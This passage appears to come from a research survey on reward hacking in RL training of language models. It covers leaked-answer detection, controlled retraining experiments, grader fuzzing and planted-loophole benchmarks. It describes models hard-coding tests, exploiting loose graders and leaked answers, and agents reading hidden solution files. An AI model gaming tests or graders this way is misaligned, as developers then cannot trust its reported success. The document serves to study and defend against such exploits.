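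For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, the test reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter monitor. In programming, the test scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1. The monitor did better when using the leak required some calculation, because the model then had to write out the steps. The two methods may therefore complement each other.

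An early reward isn't enough to identify an exploit, because a model that has memorized the answer can also give it immediately. The reference grader helps in the minus sign case, since it rejects the early answers, but it can't distinguish a leaked correct answer from a memorized one. Wang and colleagues' check of replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one is more useful for that, because a model that copies will give the wrong answer. If the early reward disappears when the numbers in the problem change, memorization is more likely.

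The test has other limits. Models that keep reasoning long after they have found the answer get high scores without cheating. If the starting model already uses the loophole, the threshold will be too high. The test is also less reliable on problems with few possible answers, since a model can guess them early. One small programming model stopped writing any reasoning once it had learned the exploit, so there was nothing to cut. Wang and colleagues advise against penalizing high scores during training, because they expect models would learn to delay the exploit until the end of their reasoning.

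## Retraining with one thing changed

Re-grading, problem-by-problem comparison and transcripts all use data from a single run, with one set of problems, one grader and one model, so several explanations can fit the same results. For example, if the hard problems also have weak tests, a large grader part on those problems could come from their difficulty or from their tests. Training two copies of the model on the same problems with different tests removes this ambiguity, because any difference between the copies beyond the normal variation between runs must come from the tests.

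### What to change

A developer can retrain with new problems, a new grader, or a larger model, keeping everything else the same. The table shows what each explanation predicts for each change. False positives that the model produced before training have their own row because these changes affect them differently from an exploit that training has made more frequent.

| Explanation | New problems, same grader | Same problems, stricter grader | Larger model, same problems and grader |
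|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized correct answers | Problem part disappears if no problem repeats | Little change | No firm prediction |
| Narrow fit | Little change unless the new problems are more varied | Little change | No firm prediction |
| Shared grader exploit | Grader part still grows | Grader part stops growing, and accuracy may rise | Grader part persists and may grow faster |
| False positives from before training | Grader part stays about the same | Training reward drops, but accuracy barely changes | Grader part shrinks if the model makes fewer mistakes |
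| Capacity limit | Same plateau | Same plateau in accuracy | Higher plateau |

Training on new problems is most informative when the run never repeats one. The data-reuse experiments described earlier came close to this comparison. Egashira and colleagues never repeated a problem, so memorization can't be why accuracy collapsed when they rewarded the word "python".

If a model memorized wrong answers from the grader's key, either replacing the problems or correcting the key would remove the effect. A developer who made only one of these changes might therefore attribute the whole effect to whichever one they changed. Four runs, one for each combination of old or new problems and old or corrected key, would show that the effect occurs only with the old problems and the old key together.

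Each change can also have side effects. New problems may be easier. Stricter tests produce more groups in which every rollout fails, which leaves the model less to learn from. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that exploits tended to take over earlier when training went from easy problems to hard ones or used more rollouts per problem.

### An experiment that changed only the tests

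In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per task. One arm of the experiment rewarded programs that passed the original tests, which Zhang calls leaky, and the other used the added tests instead.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO in both arms, using the same 250 tasks, 400 steps and five random seeds, then repeated the design with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhang used the extra tests to score both arms on 292 held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, a similar collection.

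Zhang also audited the original tests before training by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measuring how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions and decision rules before seeing the data. Results that answer those questions are confirmatory. Analyses Zhang chose later are exploratory and are weaker evidence, because a researcher who tries many analyses will find some striking results by chance.

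### Confirmatory results

After 400 steps, the models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher on the held-out tasks, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points from the leaky tests. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points, well inside that margin, and the bounds in the two replications were inside it too. But training raised held-out scores by only about 2 points in either arm, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain.

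The share of false positives among rewarded programs did not clearly rise during training. It averaged 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last, and the audit had found 15.3% before training. The model therefore inherited these errors, and training did not amplify them. Accuracy can't fall if acceptance rises while the wrong share of accepted outputs stays constant, according to the condition given earlier from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*.

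The audit was good at predicting which tasks would leak reward. Across 216 tasks, its leakiness score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives, and 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. On the 77 training tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

Zhang later preregistered 800-step runs of the two replication models, with three seeds per arm. The share of groups in which every accepted program was wrong did not grow in either model. The DeepSeek runs could reliably detect a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama runs were less sensitive and would have missed a four-point rise over the whole run about 63% of the time.

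### Exploratory results

The two arms had nearly equal held-out scores, but the leaky arm's training reward was 8.37 points higher. To find out what the leaky tests rewarded, Zhang classified all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs under written rules. An earlier plan to check only a sample failed when closer evidence overturned 6 of 20 labels.

Of the 2,821 programs, 1,342 (47.57%) were truly wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many programs came from the same few tasks. Most of the rest had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The reference solution for one task, finding the longest run of capital letters, had a bug, so 48 of the task's 102 extra tests expected wrong answers. Counting every failure on the extra tests as an error would have made the model's errors look about twice as common as Zhang could confirm.

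| Result | Qwen, 1.5B | DeepSeek, 1.3B | Llama, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between audit and leaked reward (confirmatory) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| False-positive share on leaky minus other training tasks (confirmatory) | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives that were truly wrong (exploratory) | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |
| Held-out loss from leaky tests, on tasks the audit flagged (exploratory) | 1.60 points | −1.39 points | Positive but uncertain |

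The last row is weak evidence that the leaky tests did hidden damage. With leaky tests, the Qwen models lost 1.60 points on the held-out tasks, but five tasks accounted for 60% of that loss, and the DeepSeek models did better.

Training had opportunities to reinforce wrong programs. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so only wrong programs received positive advantage. Yet the errors did not converge on a single trick. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different from one another.

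Zhang also sampled the untrained models again and kept the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, these programs gave the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models' false positives did. This suggests the leaky tests selected mistakes the models already made before training.

Existing errors can thus inflate a training reward even when the model hasn't learned to exploit the reward and does no measurably worse on new problems. The experiment supports this for small models, short tasks and at most 800 steps. It can't show whether the models memorized their training tasks, because both arms repeated the same tasks.

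### Why exploitation grew in other experiments

Exploitation did grow in Countdown-Code, in the rubric experiments and in one of the paired runs on train puzzles. These experiments differ from Zhang's in model size, training length and type of error.

Deng and colleagues found that even small models can learn to exploit a reward in short runs. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems in two environments. One had the run_tests() loophole described earlier, and the other showed some of the tests in the prompt. In the second environment, most programs that passed only the visible tests were at first ordinary wrong attempts, and clear hard-coding was much rarer. But hard-coding came to dominate in runs of up to 400 steps.

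In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, the panel scored larger models higher, but exploitation grew about as much in them as in the 7B model. By contrast, larger Qwen2.5 models hacked more in the comparison on exploitable programming tests described earlier.

| Experiment | Model size | Steps | Type of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | 1B to 1.5B | 400 to 800 | Different gaps in each task's tests | Wrong share did not grow |
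| Deng and colleagues | 0.6B and 4B | Up to 400 | A trick that works on many problems | Exploit became dominant |
| Egashira and colleagues | 1.7B and 7B | 500 | Random errors | Slower learning |
| Egashira and colleagues | 1.7B and 7B | 500 | A rewarded word | Plateau or collapse |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7B to 32B | About 450 | Misread rubric criteria | Exploitation grew at every size |

The type of error fits the results best. Li and colleagues propose that studies disagree because training suppresses wrong answers that the grader accepts on few problems and can amplify those it accepts on many. In their multiplication experiments, how widely an error was shared across problems explained 43% of the variation in how far training shifted the odds toward wrong answers, while the grader's false-positive rate explained 12%. The MBPP errors were mostly specific to one task, whereas hard-coding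 works wherever the model can see the tests. But LeetCode problems are also harder than MBPP tasks, so training has fewer honest solutions to reinforce instead of hard-coding.

Errors that reject correct answers have a different effect. When Egashira and colleagues' grader rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Using an exact grader once every ten steps largely repaired the runs that had reached a plateau, but preventing the worst collapse required using it every other step.

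### When stricter tests improved the model

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only the tests and obtained a different result. They trained 4-billion-parameter agents to fix bugs in software repositories. An audit had found that the tests for nearly a third of 17,861 tasks gave full reward to a plausible but wrong fix. Liu and colleagues strengthened such tests, then trained two models on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the old tests and one with the new.

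The stronger tests lowered the apparent success rate in training but improved held-out performance. The held-out score reached 59.1 by step 200 with the stronger tests, but never exceeded 55.5 in 350 steps with the original ones. The weaker original tests therefore hurt held-out performance, but we can't tell from the scores whether the model learned to exploit them or only received a poorer training signal.

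The harm may have been easier to see in Liu and colleagues' experiment than in Zhang's because Liu and colleagues concentrated on tasks with weak tests, whereas fewer than a third of Zhang's training tasks had a measured leak. Zhang's models also improved so little overall that there was not much progress to lose.

### What a larger model can show

The most direct test for a capacity limit is to train a larger model on the same problems with the same grader. Before training, Liu and colleagues' 9B model led their 4B model by 8.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and by 10.9 points on the newer SWE-bench Pro-v2. After training, its lead was only 0.7 points on Verified but still 10.5 on Pro-v2.

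The training software can also cause a plateau. Liu and colleagues repeatedly trained the 4B model on 160 tasks, each of which it had already solved at least once in four attempts. Its training success stayed around 80%, which could easily have been mistaken for the model's limit. After they corrected inconsistencies between the software that generated rollouts and the software that updated the model, training success reached 95.8% with the same recipe.

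### Searching a grader for errors before training

Retraining is expensive, so a developer may first search the grader for false positives. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* does this by adapting fuzzing, which tests software with many deliberately awkward inputs. The fuzzer changes correct outputs in known ways, such as adding a contradictory answer, and runs a loose and a strict grader on the results. An output that only the loose grader accepts points to a possible exploit.

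Loose graders with planted bugs accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict graders accepted none. Requiring a marked final answer cut the rate for mathematics to 23%, and also checking numbers more exactly cut it to zero. A simple search using only rewards found an exploit within four attempts in all 100 mathematics trials.

The result was less dramatic for an existing grader, the open-source library math-verify, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer. The paper did not involve training a language model, so it shows which errors exist but not which ones training would amplify.

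The result of such a search also depends on which model does it. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests for 49 software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8% on average. When Rajan did not show Sonnet 5.5 the reference fix, 31% of its supposed exploits were actually that fix. Running every patch and comparing its behaviour with the reference avoided counting these as exploits. The model calls for the attacks and comparisons cost $14.36.

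Repairs need the same care, because 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to block the exploits also rejected the reference fix. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) alternated attacks and repairs for 15 rounds on 102 computer tasks. The attack success rate fell from 69.9% to 12.1%, while the honest success rate fell only from 93.1% to 91.2%. Without checks on the repairs, the honest success rate fell to 71.2%.

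A training run needs monitoring even if its environments were audited beforehand. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its environments were audited before training and still received 305 fixes across 114 of their repositories during the run.

### Planting loopholes that a program can detect

Another approach is to add a loophole and record every use of it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave models text games alongside a simulated file system that contained temptations, such as a hidden solution or buggy game code. A program flagged any use of them, so no human or model judge had to interpret the transcript.

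Twelve models playing 21 games used a planted loophole in 17.2% of trajectories on average. The rate was 34.8% for bugs in the game code but 3.8% for files that let a model tamper with its opponent's instructions. Hacking generally increased as games got harder. In a series of word games with a shared memory, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again, so exploitation can spread within a session without training.

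In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 realistic computer tasks. They left the solution and tests in a folder and logged every access. Without a warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning against unintended solutions reduced that to 15.9%, and an instruction not to read solutions or tests reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% without a warning to 59.8% with the general warning.

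A logged access shows that the agent opened the file, but not that this raised its score. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution and said so in its final report. The rates also exclude any loophole that the researchers did not plant. Because these studies tested finished agents, they measured how willing the agents were to use a loophole, but could not show whether that use grew during training. To measure growth, a developer would have to plant the loophole in a training environment and count its use at each checkpoint.

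### Cost and the number of runs

Deng and colleagues' 325 training runs took about 9,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, or 28 hours per run, for models of at most 4 billion parameters. They needed repeated runs because the same recipe could lead to exploitation at very different times. When they used five runs of a recipe to predict the median step at which exploits reached half of all outputs in five other runs, the average error was 23.5%. A developer who trains only once with each grader could easily mistake this variation for the effect of the new grader.

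The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If the difference between paired runs has standard deviation $s$, then detecting a true difference $\delta$ with 80% probability in a one-sided 5% test takes roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.49\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

pairs. The variation between seeds in Zhang's experiment implies that $s$ is about 0.84 points. About eight pairs would be enough to detect a loss of 0.75 points, but a loss of 0.20 points would take about 110. At Deng and colleagues' cost per run, those 110 pairs would use about 6,000 processor-hours.

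Deng and colleagues reduced the need for retraining with a simulator that learns how rewarded behaviour on one problem affects behaviour on others. They fitted it to ten runs of the 0.6B model and predicted when exploitation would take over in the 4B model. The average error was 11.3%, lower than that of estimates from five real runs of the larger model. But the simulator needs earlier runs in the same environment and a detector for the exploit, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has identified.
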